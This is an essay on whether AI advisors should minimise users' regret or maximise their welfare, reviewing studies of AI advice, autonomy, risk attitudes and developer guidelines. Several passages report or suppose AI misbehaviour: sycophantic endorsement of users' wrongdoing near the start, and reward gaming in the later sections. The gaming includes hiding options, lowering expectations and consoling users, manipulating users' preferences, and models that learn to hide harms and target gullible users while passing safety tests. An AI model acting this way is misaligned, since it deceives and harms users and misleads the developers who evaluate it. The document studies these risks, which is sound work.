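Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

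In one case described by The Decoder, a person asked whether it had been acceptable to hang trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided any cans.

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI system made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. It also made them trust the system more. A developer that trains on users' approval therefore has an incentive to keep the system sycophantic.

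This research suggests how minimizing regret could seriously harm users. An advisor that keeps telling a user she was right could make her less likely to regret what she did. Suppose she quarrels with her sister, asks the advisor whether she went too far, and hears that her anger was justified. She might feel no regret and lose touch with her sister. If the advisor's goal were to minimize regret, this would be a success. But the experiments measured people's intentions soon after a conversation, not whether the conversation led them to regret a quarrel less or lose a relationship.

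An advisor that disagrees more often is not necessarily better. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied replies to 1,280 personal problems posted on Reddit. They classified between 91.3% and 99.8% of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as constructively supportive, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. Human respondents more often challenged the poster or gave purely practical help.

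This result differs from sycophancy, because Kumar and colleagues put replies that comforted someone without respecting her judgment or the facts in a separate category. The models' usual reply was reasonable, but they gave it to nearly everyone. This pattern, together with the evidence on caution in AI advice, suggests that current advisors adapt too little to the person and her problem.

The researchers then trained a small model, OLMo-3-7B, to imitate human replies. It challenged people much more often, but many of its challenges were cynical and offered no way forward. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience giving advice ranked the replies twice, first by what the person would want now and then by what would help them make progress in the longer term, even if it was less comforting. They placed the imitating models above the original in only 23% to 25% of the first rankings and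 25% to 26% of the second.

The two rankings were more useful in a later study with 159 people. This time, the researchers used the human replies only to teach the model when to comfort, challenge or give practical help, then trained it to express each approach well. Raters expected this model's replies to help more in the longer term than the original model's, but rated the two about equally on what the person would want now. They also thought the new model's replies were more likely to cause harm.

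A developer could use separate rankings to notice when a comforting reply does a user little good. But the raters weren't the people with the problems, and like the people who gave immediate ratings in the shopping study, they had to guess what would help before seeing the outcome. A persuasive reply could mislead them in the same way.

### What happened after people took the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group discussed hobbies and interests with the same model. All participants answered questions about their mood and well-being before the conversation, immediately afterwards, and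 two to three weeks later.

By the final survey, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed advice about health (73.0%) more often than advice about careers (64.8%). More than 60% said they had followed the advice even when it was hard to reverse, time-consuming or likely to have major consequences.

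The advice did not improve well-being more than a conversation about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. The difference had disappeared after two to three weeks. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People with more energy or motivation may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better.

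As with decision aids, a few people could have benefited a lot even though the average difference was close to zero. The estimated difference in well-being at the final survey was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so a small average gain is also possible. A few weeks is too short to judge advice about a career. Because the control group talked to a chatbot too, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

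The trial's main results cover mood, well-being, symptoms of anxiety and depression, and whether people thought the advice had made them feel better. They don't include regret, so we don't know whether people regretted following the advice or ignoring it.

Google DeepMind researchers did ask about regret in a study of personalized advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 992 people who discussed their relationships with an AI model daily for five days. One version of the model was given no background on them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a summary of a long questionnaire they had completed beforehand.

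At the end of the study, participants reported how much they regretted sharing information or the decisions they had made. Neither kind of personalization made a significant difference to their answers. This is weak evidence about regret over advice, because the question also covered sharing private information, and five days gave people little time to see how their decisions turned out. All the groups received AI advice, so the study can't show whether it causes more or less regret than a friend's advice.

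The evidence on whether personalization makes people more receptive to advice is mixed. In the UK trial, 77.7% of people followed the advice when the model had personal information about them, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. In the DeepMind study, people were less receptive to the personalized models after the first conversation, though receptiveness rose in all groups over the five days. The researchers suggest that a model that already seems to know the user may feel intrusive at first. The UK trial provides better evidence of influence because researchers asked people weeks later what they had done, although it relied on self-reports.

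By the end of the DeepMind study, after repeated use, participants were more comfortable asking an AI chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. People who consult an AI advisor instead of those who know them may lose a useful check on its advice. A friend might remember that the user was miserable the last time she worked without a salary, even if the user doesn't mention this when asking the advisor about the venture.

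### Simulating a lifetime of advice

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues simulated what would happen to people who followed AI advice from age 22 to 90. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes the method. The researchers asked 1,000 people to write prompts describing their situation and asking how much to spend and how to invest. They then created simulated people with random changes in their jobs, incomes and investment returns. At each stage, they gave prompts from real people in similar situations to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, and had the simulated person follow the advice.

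The researchers compared the results with standard economic models of how people should save and invest over a lifetime. The advice was better than they had expected. It moved people toward saving more while working, investing in diversified stock funds and taking less risk as they grew older. Most simulated people over 30 built up substantial savings.

The advice was worse at responding to change. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the advice for people who had lost their jobs was to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings to live on. The models also tended to let the mix of investments drift as prices changed, and the spending they recommended in retirement was too low. More detailed prompts improved the advice on spending and saving but did not stop the investment mix from drifting.

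Small differences in the advice added up over the years. Prompts from people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people with high literacy, even with the same income and investment returns. Prompts from people who had never asked AI for financial advice led to nearly $100,000 less than prompts from those who had. Women's prompts led to nearly $60,000 less than men's, largely because the models recommended fewer stocks. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock holdings to how men and women wrote their prompts, and the rest to the stated gender itself, because the models gave different advice when only that was changed.

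The simulation captures effects that an immediate rating could not, since nobody can tell from one reply that similar advice will cost them $50,000 by age 60. But wealth is only part of welfare. Someone who saves more at 35 has less to spend that year on herself or her children, and someone who holds fewer stocks accepts lower average returns for a smaller risk of a large loss. The economic models account for some of these trade-offs, but differences in wealth alone don't show who received worse advice.

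The simulated people also can't feel regret. A real investor who follows the advice and sees her stocks fall sharply at 58 may regret it, sell everything and miss the recovery. She would then have been richer with advice to hold fewer stocks, even though that advice would earn less for a simulated investor who never panics. Developers would have to include the chance that regret makes people abandon the advice to estimate how well it would work in practice.

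## When a user asks to be spared regret

A user who wants advice on a big decision may add, "I just don't want to regret this." An advisor could treat that remark as an instruction. The argument for doing so is short:

1. The user says that what she wants above all is not to regret her choice.
2. People may set the aims of the advice they seek about their own lives.
3. So the advisor should minimize her regret.

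This is an argument from autonomy, a person's right to run her own life. An advisor that ignored the request in favor of a better option could be accused of paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for her own good.

Three cases help test the argument. An investor is deciding whether to put $50,000 in a stock fund or a savings account. A patient is considering an operation on a knee that is painful but bearable. A woman is deciding whether to have a child with her partner. Each tells the advisor that avoiding regret matters most.

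### Testing the argument from autonomy

The first premise is true in all three cases, but each request is ambiguous. The investor may be afraid of losing his savings, which favors the savings account, or of watching his friends get rich without him, which favors the fund. The patient may mean "tell me now about anything that would make me wish I hadn't done this", in which case an honest list of side effects gives her what she wants. The woman may fear regret whichever way she decides, so her wish doesn't yet favor either choice.

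"Above all" is also a strong phrase. Suppose the patient's welfare with the bad knee is 50 units. The operation has a 0.8 chance of raising this to 70 and a 0.2 chance of lowering it to 30, so her welfare would average 62 with it. If it goes badly, she will feel 20 units of regret. If she declines, she will feel none, because she will never learn how it would have gone. An advisor that put avoiding regret above everything else would tell her to live with the knee. She would give up an average of 12 units of welfare to avoid an average of 4 units of regret. Many patients would probably withdraw the words "above all" once they saw these figures.

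The second premise is most convincing for the investor. It's his money, and if he would rather sleep well than be rich, no advisor has the standing to tell him he is wrong. The patient has similar authority over her own body. The woman has more say than anyone else over whether she becomes pregnant, but her decision also affects her partner and a possible child, and the aim of sparing her regret leaves both out. An advisor can accept her aim and still ask what her partner wants.

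In every case, the user has authority over what the advisor aims for but not over the facts, just as a taxi passenger can choose to go to the airport but can't decide whether the bridge is open.

Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, because some of the easiest ways to minimize regret are disrespectful to the user, who would reject them. The advisor could discourage the investor from ever checking how the fund performed, avoid mentioning a treatment that might have suited the patient better, or assure the woman for years that she chose well, whatever happened.

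We can repair the argument by requiring the advisor to use only honest methods that the user would accept if she knew about them. It then supports the more modest conclusion that the advisor should give regret as much weight as the user wants, and tell her what she will give up as a result.

### Wishes about ends and wishes about means

Someone who asks to be spared regret may want this as an end in itself, even if it leaves her less happy overall. Or she may want it as a means, because she assumes that avoiding regret will make her happier.

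The second kind of wish depends on a forecast, and people often mispredict their regret. The user in the job example may expect 30 units of regret after a failed venture when she would feel only 15, which is too little to justify staying. An advisor with good evidence for the lower figure can give it to her and ask again what she wants to do. If she then decides to leave, the advisor has helped her get what she wanted all along. This isn't paternalistic, because the advisor only gives her information and she still makes the decision.

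An advisor can help separate the two wishes by asking, "If leaving would make your life better even after counting the regret, would you still rather stay?" A user who answers "of course not" wanted to avoid regret only as a means to a better life. A user who says yes may want to avoid regret for its own sake, or may doubt the advisor's figures, so it is worth asking why.

The investor probably wants to avoid regret as a means to something else, since he presumably wants the money for something and the peace of mind to enjoy it. The patient may want to avoid regret for its own sake. Perhaps her mother blamed herself for decades over an operation, and the patient has resolved never to be in that position, whatever the consequences. A corrected forecast of regret is less decisive for the woman deciding whether to have a child, because parents' gladness is poor evidence that having children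 was the better choice.

Wanting to avoid regret as an end in itself doesn't necessarily conflict with a user's welfare, since on a desire theory avoiding regret may be part of what makes her life go well. Even if it does conflict, the choice is hers, but the advisor should tell her how much welfare she would give up. In the job example, that is 1.5 units if the advisor's lower estimate of her regret is right. Someone could sensibly give up that much for an aim she cares about, but she might not give up 30.

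Most people have never sorted their wishes in this way, and some will give an unclear answer. It is then safer to assume that the wish is about means. If that assumption is wrong, the user hears some information she didn't need, whereas wrongly assuming a wish about ends could leave her in the wrong job because of a mistaken forecast. But once she has heard the forecast and repeated her wish, she has answered the question, and asking again would put pressure on her.

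### Should a regret-prone investor hold a different portfolio?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that advisors should accommodate clients who are prone to regret. *Why Advisors Need To Measure Regret* (Murphy, 2018) reports a talk Kahneman gave to financial advisors in Chicago. He told them that minimizing regret and maximizing profit are different goals, and that the best mix of investments for a regret-prone client differs from the best mix for other people. He wanted advisors to measure clients' attitudes to regret and give them advice "they can live with".

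Part of his reasoning was practical. A client who can't bear a loss may sell at the worst moment or change advisors whenever something goes wrong. Suppose the investor's $50,000 would grow to an average of $150,000 over twenty years in the stock fund if he held on, but only to $60,000 if he sold in a crash. If he has a 50% chance of selling, the fund gives him $105,000 on average. A mix of stocks and savings might grow to only $120,000 if he held on and $60,000 if he sold, but with just a 10% chance of selling, he would average $114,000. The cautious portfolio would leave him $9,000 richer on average, even before counting how he feels.

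One objection is that this advice entrenches the investor's fear. If he never sits through a crash, he never finds out that he can, and his fear justifies another cautious portfolio each year. In the example, the stock fund becomes the better choice on average once his chance of selling falls below 40%, so a little experience or coaching could be worth a lot of money to him.

Kahneman's suggestion partly answers the objection. He recommended giving each client two portfolios, one safer and one riskier, with separate management and results. As Murphy points out, this is more a psychological solution than a financial one, because both portfolios draw on the same wealth. But it would let the investor watch a small part of his savings fall and recover without endangering the rest. An advisor could then ask him every year or two whether he still minds losses as much.

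People can't get this kind of practice with surgery or parenthood, because they can't try a smaller version first to see how much they regret it. The objection from entrenchment is therefore weaker in these cases, and an advisor has more reason to accept the person's tendency to regret as it is, provided the estimate is good.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

The test for nudges mentioned earlier, from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, seems to respect both autonomy and welfare. The test is whether people end up better off "as judged by themselves", so an advisor that follows it doesn't need its own theory of welfare.

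In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) applies this way of thinking to "choice engines", tools that recommend one or more options based on some information about a person and her preferences. Someone buying a laptop might enter a price limit of $1,200, a weight under three pounds and a battery life of eight hours. Sunstein focuses mainly on choices where people lack information or have biases that hurt their future selves. A car buyer may refuse to pay $800 more for a model that would save her $8,000 in fuel, because she gives more weight to costs today than to savings later. An AI system need not share this bias, although Sunstein warns that it might, or might have new ones.

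He argues for personalized advice partly because uniform help often reaches the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than those who struggle with it. Home energy reports save people money on average, but some would pay not to receive them. A warning like "You might regret this" could similarly frighten a user who is already too cautious and have no effect on a reckless one. Some users will want to hear how a rejected option turned out and others won't, but an advisor, unlike a printed label, can ask each user which they prefer.

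Choice engines can be paternalistic to different degrees. In Sunstein's example of a retirement plan, an engine that only lists suitable options is not paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one might ask "are you sure you want to?" or require several clicks before an employee could pick a high-fee plan. A highly paternalistic one would allow only the plan it rated best. Sunstein favors considerable freedom of choice because people care about different things. He also worries about engines that serve their owners' interests, for instance by enrolling workers in expensive plans.

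The main difficulty with "as judged by themselves" is that people's judgments change over time, so an advisor can get the answer it wants by choosing when to ask. The investor may be pleased with the stock fund on the day he buys it, furious during a crash three years later, and pleased again at retirement. The patient may regret her operation during a painful first month and be grateful after a year.

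Sunstein acknowledges a version of this problem in *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* (2018). He separates cases where people have clear preferences beforehand, or want help with self-control, from cases where the steering shapes what they later prefer. He accepts that the "as judged by themselves" standard may not identify a single answer in the latter.

The three cases differ in how serious this is. The investor's values hardly change between the purchase and retirement, so his later judgment is simply better informed and should usually count for more than his mood in a crash. The same is roughly true of the patient. The woman may come to value different things once she has a child, in which case neither her earlier nor her later judgment is neutral. The advisor could ask all three beforehand which later judgment they want to count. An answer such as "I care how I'll feel in ten years,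 and I can put up with a bad spring" would help the advisor far more than a general wish to avoid regret.

### When the user has not stated an attitude to risk

Many users will ask whether to take a job or buy a fund without mentioning risk or regret. The advisor still has to give possible bad outcomes some weight. Maximizing expected welfare is one way to do this, but choosing it also means choosing an attitude toward risk and regret.

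The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to the worse outcomes of a gamble. For a gamble with two outcomes, her theory gives the value

*worst* + *r*(*p*) × (*best* − *worst*),

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected welfare. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the person is cautious, and the venture in the job example is worth 0.49 × 80 = 39.2 units to her, so she should stay. Leaving is better only if *r*(0.7) is above 0.625.

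In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak proposes a default for choosing on behalf of someone else. If we know their attitude to risk, we should use it. Otherwise, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, so that we don't expose them to a risk they could reasonably refuse.

This default might not spare the user regret. The table applies three rules to the original venture and to the long shot from earlier, which has a 0.1 chance of being worth 400 units and is otherwise worth nothing. Staying in the job is worth 50 in both cases.

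| Rule | Original venture | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected welfare | Leave (56) | Stay (40) |
| Cautious attitude, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Stay (39.2) | Stay (4) |
| Minimize average squared shortfall | Stay | Leave |

The figures in brackets are the value of leaving. A cautious person looks at how badly an option could turn out, while a regret-averse person also looks at what she could miss. An advisor that responds to "I don't want to regret this" by recommending the safest option has confused the two, and could give a user who dreads missing out the opposite of what she asked for.

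Buchak's principle fits an AI agent that invests a user's money while she is asleep, but it may apply less to an advisor, because the user makes the final choice and can say how she feels about risk. Caution also has drawbacks if, as Levitt's coin-toss study suggests, undecided people already wait too long to make changes.

Johanna Thoma, another philosopher, raises a problem specific to artificial agents in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022). She asks whether such an agent is a proxy for the individual user, who faces a choice once, or for the designers or regulators, whose decisions affect many choices at once.

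The answer matters because risk looks different from the developer's position than from the user's. If 10,000 users each leave a job for a venture with a 0.7 chance of success, and the ventures don't affect one another, between 6,800 and 7,200 will almost certainly succeed. The average result will then be between 54 and 58 units, above the 50 they would have had by staying. From the developer's position, leaving is hardly a gamble, even for someone very cautious. But each user has a 30% chance of ending up with nothing, and she can't share in the gains of those who succeed.

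Thoma regards the problem as difficult. For advice about a person's own life, though, the user's perspective seems the right one, because she alone lives with the result. The developer also can't always count on results averaging out across users, since a recession could ruin thousands of ventures at once. When a user makes many small choices, such as whether to insure a phone or a suitcase, her gains and losses even out over the years, and an advisor can reasonably go by the averages. For a decision about a career or an operation, it should ask about her attitude to risk. If she won't say, it can show her what a cautious person and a bolder one would do, instead of assuming an attitude for her without telling her.

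### What people want from AI advisors

Wiesenfeld and Nov asked members of the public to judge four designs for an advisor in a health scenario and a finance scenario. Two designs, "outcome efficacy" and "outcome expectancy", came from the side of the moral debate that stresses results. The other two put the user's agency first. Under "complete agency", the advisor gives only information, and under "guided agency", it also gives a recommendation.

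Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred to get both information and a recommendation from a human expert, but only information from an AI system. On this evidence, many people would want an AI advisor to set out the facts and leave the decision to them, rather than try to minimize their anticipated regret or maximize their realized welfare.

However, what people say they want from an advisor may not match how they use one. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov, who note that many people use AI agents that make decisions for them, and ask whether designers should go by stated preferences or by behavior. They also cite research in which people were much more willing to follow advice from a human than from an AI system, but the difference almost disappeared when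 the system seemed more human. In the UK trial described earlier, three-quarters of people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot said they had followed its advice.

What users do isn't automatically a better guide to their preferences than what they say. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice at midnight may still sincerely prefer an advisor that leaves decisions to her. A developer could respect both her behavior and her stated preference by having the advisor give information first and a recommendation when she asks for one. Even an advisor that offers only facts has to choose which options to list and which risks to mention first, so it can't entirely avoid influencing her.

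People may also want less advice from AI systems in the cases where regret matters most. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know*, a research summary from the American Marketing Association, recommends AI for routine tasks and future planning, and human advisors for emotionally charged or personal decisions. The recommendation is for firms that want customers to trust them, so it concerns which advice people accept, not which advice is better.

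### What developers tell their models to do

In their published guidelines for model behavior, Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models to balance what a user requests with what would be good for her, but neither company tells its models to minimize regret or to maximize welfare.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, says the model should consider a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and well-being. In the job example, the user's immediate desire might be reassurance, and her deeper goal a working life she will be content with. The document also says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, voice its concerns when it disagrees, and give weight to a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

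Anthropic's test for healthy reliance on Claude is whether a user would endorse it on reflection. This shifts some weight from what she says now to what she would say after thinking it over. The test therefore favors her long-term interest more than a rule of following requests would, although she still makes the final decision.

Askell and colleagues also don't want Claude to spare users regret by lying, even with the white lies that many people consider kind. If the user stays in her job and later asks whether the company would have succeeded, Claude may not tell her that it was doomed when the evidence suggests otherwise. But Claude doesn't have to volunteer an opinion to a user who would rather not know.

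OpenAI leans more toward stated wishes. Its *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximize users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. In October 2026, the company rebuilt the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

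*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version that deals directly with regret. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, she might come to regret an angry email. The model can raise such considerations, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

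This works well for the angry email. It is harder to apply when the user has asked the model to spare her regret, because carrying out her request requires the model to predict what she will regret. The most natural reading is that the model should tell her which option it expects her to regret less, explain why, and leave the choice to her. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that the new examples in general have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

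*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, goes into more detail about advice. It contains draft text that a developer could add to documents like these. Under this text, the advisor should be willing to disagree, but should normally help with a choice it thinks is mistaken, because "it's their decision, not yours". When the stakes are high, it should also ask whether the user is deciding in the right way, for instance whether she needs more information or has overlooked an option between the two she mentioned.

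Forethought gives an example close to the job example, in which a product manager at a bank feels restless and wonders about starting a company. Forethought recommends that the advisor ask what is behind the restlessness and, when the user mentions monotony and a lack of meaning, warn that many founders find their work monotonous too. Asking about the user's reasons can both reduce anticipated regret and improve realized welfare. If the user in the job example mainly wants a change from routine, a move within her current firm might give her most of the benefit with much less to regret.

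Forethought's draft is a tentative proposal based on a couple of days' work, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. Its rule of thumb is to challenge how a user sees her decision if she would thank the advisor "either now or in hindsight". That leaves open what to do when her reactions now and later would differ. A user who wants to hear that she is right to stay may resent being asked about it tonight and be grateful in five years, or the reverse. Forethought's advice to hold back if she would find the challenge frustrating favors her immediate reaction, except when the stakes are high. The stakes usually are high in decisions about a career, an operation or a child, so an advisor following the draft would ask the unwelcome question and then help her do what she decides.

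## Measuring and checking either target

Nobody can observe regret or welfare directly, so a developer checking whether an AI advisor meets either target has to measure a substitute, such as users' survey answers or whether they quit their jobs. Every substitute leaves something out, and an advisor trained to improve it may do so without reducing regret or increasing welfare.

### What a developer can measure

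| Measure | What it captures | When it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret the user predicts | What she fears and what she thinks is at stake | Before the choice | Her errors about her own future feelings |
| Regret the model predicts | What tends to happen to people like her | Before the choice | Facts she hasn't disclosed, and unusually good or bad outcomes |
| Regret the user reports at set delays | How she judges the choice at that point | Weeks to years later | Losses she never learns about |
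| Reversals, such as returns or resignations | Dissatisfaction strong enough to act on | Whenever she reverses the choice | Bad choices she can't undo or can't afford to undo |
| Life satisfaction | Her judgment of her life as a whole | Before the choice and months or years later | How much of any change the choice caused |
| Day-to-day mood | How her days feel | Repeatedly, from the first week | Purpose, achievement and security |
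| Progress on goals she set beforehand | Whether she is getting what she set out to get | Once the goals have had time to succeed or fail | Goals she was right to give up |

Only the first two measures are available when the advisor gives advice, and both are forecasts. For reported regret, the developer should decide in advance how long after the decision to survey people, because regrets change over time and the developer could otherwise pick a date that gives a flattering result. The Decision Regret Scale is the obvious questionnaire, although its score partly reflects bad outcomes even when the person doesn't regret the choice.

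The best evidence on forecasts by AI models concerns life satisfaction rather than regret. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six models the survey profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. The models got the average effect of income roughly right. Each step up a ten-step income scale was associated with 0.22 points more actual satisfaction and 0.24 to 0.28 points more predicted satisfaction. But the predictions varied far less than actual satisfaction. Within income groups, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 points for actual satisfaction, 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions, and 1.64 for those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most varied of the six.

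Some of this narrowing is harmless, because a best guess about each person leaves out luck and so good guesses should vary less than actual outcomes. But an advisor that treated these guesses as outcomes would miss almost all of the bad outcomes that people regret. If satisfaction followed a bell curve around 7, a standard deviation of 2.17 would put about 18% of people below 5, while one of 0.86 would put only 1% there.

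The forecasts can also lean toward one option. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found that four earlier models gave too little weight to people's sense of freedom and exaggerated the harm of unemployment. In the job example, both errors would favor staying, because a model would undervalue the independence of running a company and overestimate the harm of ending up without a job.

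People who score advice from outside may also lack relevant facts about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rater scored the advice at about 5 out of 7 without information about the user, but at about 3 when given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. Adding personal details to the user's question before the models answered did not close the gap, even when professionals had picked the most important details. The researchers did not validate the rater against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The result is still a good reason to judge advice by what happened to the person who took it, or at least to give the rater information about that person.

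A single mood score can hide changes in how someone feels. A founder may be both more excited and more anxious than she was in her old job, and the two changes could cancel out in the score. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app for students, measured positive and negative feelings separately and found that the app seemed to work mainly on the positive ones.

Progress is easier to check against a specific goal, such as "ten paying customers by June", than a vague one, such as "do something meaningful". *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 543 people used one of five chatbots designed to help them set specific goals and plans. But an advisor judged on users' progress shouldn't also help write their goals, because it could suggest easy ones. Users should record their goals before they ask for advice.

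### Low regret without good advice

Suppose a developer trains an advisor to minimize the regret users report after a year. Training reinforces whatever the advisor did in conversations that led to low reported regret. Better choices lower regret, but so do several other things.

The advisor could keep users from learning how the rejected option turned out. In the job example, if the advisor persuaded a user who stayed in her job to ignore her former colleague's news, her expected regret could fall from 21 units to 0. That would improve the advisor's score more than most career advice could.

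It could also shorten the list of options. A user who never hears that her employer offers unpaid leave can't regret turning it down.

An advisor can reduce a user's regret by lowering her expectations, even if she gets no news of the venture. If she believes it had a 0.7 chance of success, she will imagine missing 21 units on average by staying, but only 9 if the advisor has told her the chance was 0.3. Ratings collected at the end of a conversation encourage an advisor to promise too much, but those collected a year later could encourage it to promise too little, because a user who expected a bad outcome is easier to please.

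After the choice, the advisor could talk her into contentment by telling her every month how wise she was to stay. This is the hardest case to judge, because making peace with a decision does make people feel better, and a friend might say the same things. But we can't tell from a low regret score whether the advisor helped her choose well or just consoled her after a bad choice.

An advisor judged by how often users reverse their choices can game the measure in a different way, by recommending choices they can't reverse, such as surgery. This can also lower reported regret, because people make the best of choices they can't undo, as Gilbert and Ebert's students did with their photographs. An advisor trained on either measure could learn to discourage the user from asking her employer to hold her job open, even though that arrangement would be worth up to 15 units to her.

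A developer can catch some of this by checking the advice itself. An independent expert can list the options for a sample of users and see which ones the advisor left out. If the advisor gave each of a set of ventures a 30% chance of success and 70% of them succeed, its forecasts were too pessimistic. Contentment is harder to audit and requires comparing groups of users who received the same amount of attention after choosing.

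### When the advice changes the judge

A welfare score has a related weakness if it depends on what the user values at the time she is asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) is the standard analysis of this problem. Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person's preferences stay fixed, but the paper analyzes cases where they change and the system can cause the change.

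In one of their examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is positive from the third exposure onward. If it counts only his final judgment, one exposure is enough for a positive score, because Bob approves of it by the time anyone asks him.

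Asking users at follow-up whether they regret their choice or how satisfied they are is a version of that final judgment. Relying on it seems sensible because people usually know more later. Carroll and colleagues object that this gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people, since it ignores the objections their earlier selves would have made.

Going by the person's original preferences isn't safe either. In another example, Alice asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction. An assistant bound to her original wishes would have to refuse her forever, no matter how good her reasons for changing her mind.

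Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They propose a test called unambiguous desirability, which lets the system influence a person only if the result would be at least as good as what would have happened without the system, judged by every set of values she could come to hold. In many cases, the system can pass this test only by doing nothing.

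The test can also be too permissive. The woman in Pettigrew's table ranks adoption slightly higher at every point, so an advisor that steered her toward it would pass, even though she would end up valuing her life at 12 instead of 120. The advisor would pass because the test compares options only within each set of values, not across sets.

Later experiments suggest the worry is realistic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned not to mention the harmful consequences. Williams and colleagues admit this setup was unrealistic.

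Another of their results matters more for a welfare score. They made only some of the simulated users gullible, meaning they would reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging their bad habits. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged those habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. The harm would hardly change an average over all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed it too, and adding safety examples to the training mostly improved the test results rather than the behavior. Developers therefore need to look at outcomes for dependent or easily persuaded users separately.

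Besides pleasing such users, an advisor could raise its welfare score unfairly by attracting people who are already content, or by losing the unhappy ones before the follow-up survey. It could also favor options that look good at six months, when a founder, for example, still has her savings. Even an advisor that does nothing may appear to help, because people often ask for advice when their lives are going badly and would have felt better a few months later anyway.

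Real conversations can shift what people value, at least briefly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and it had almost disappeared by the next task.

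These participants were advising strangers, so they had less at stake than someone deciding about her own life. A temporary shift in values may still matter if she resigns that evening. Because the shift can be temporary, a developer shouldn't ask about values immediately after the conversation. Asking users whether they felt influenced would help little, since participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose values shifted.

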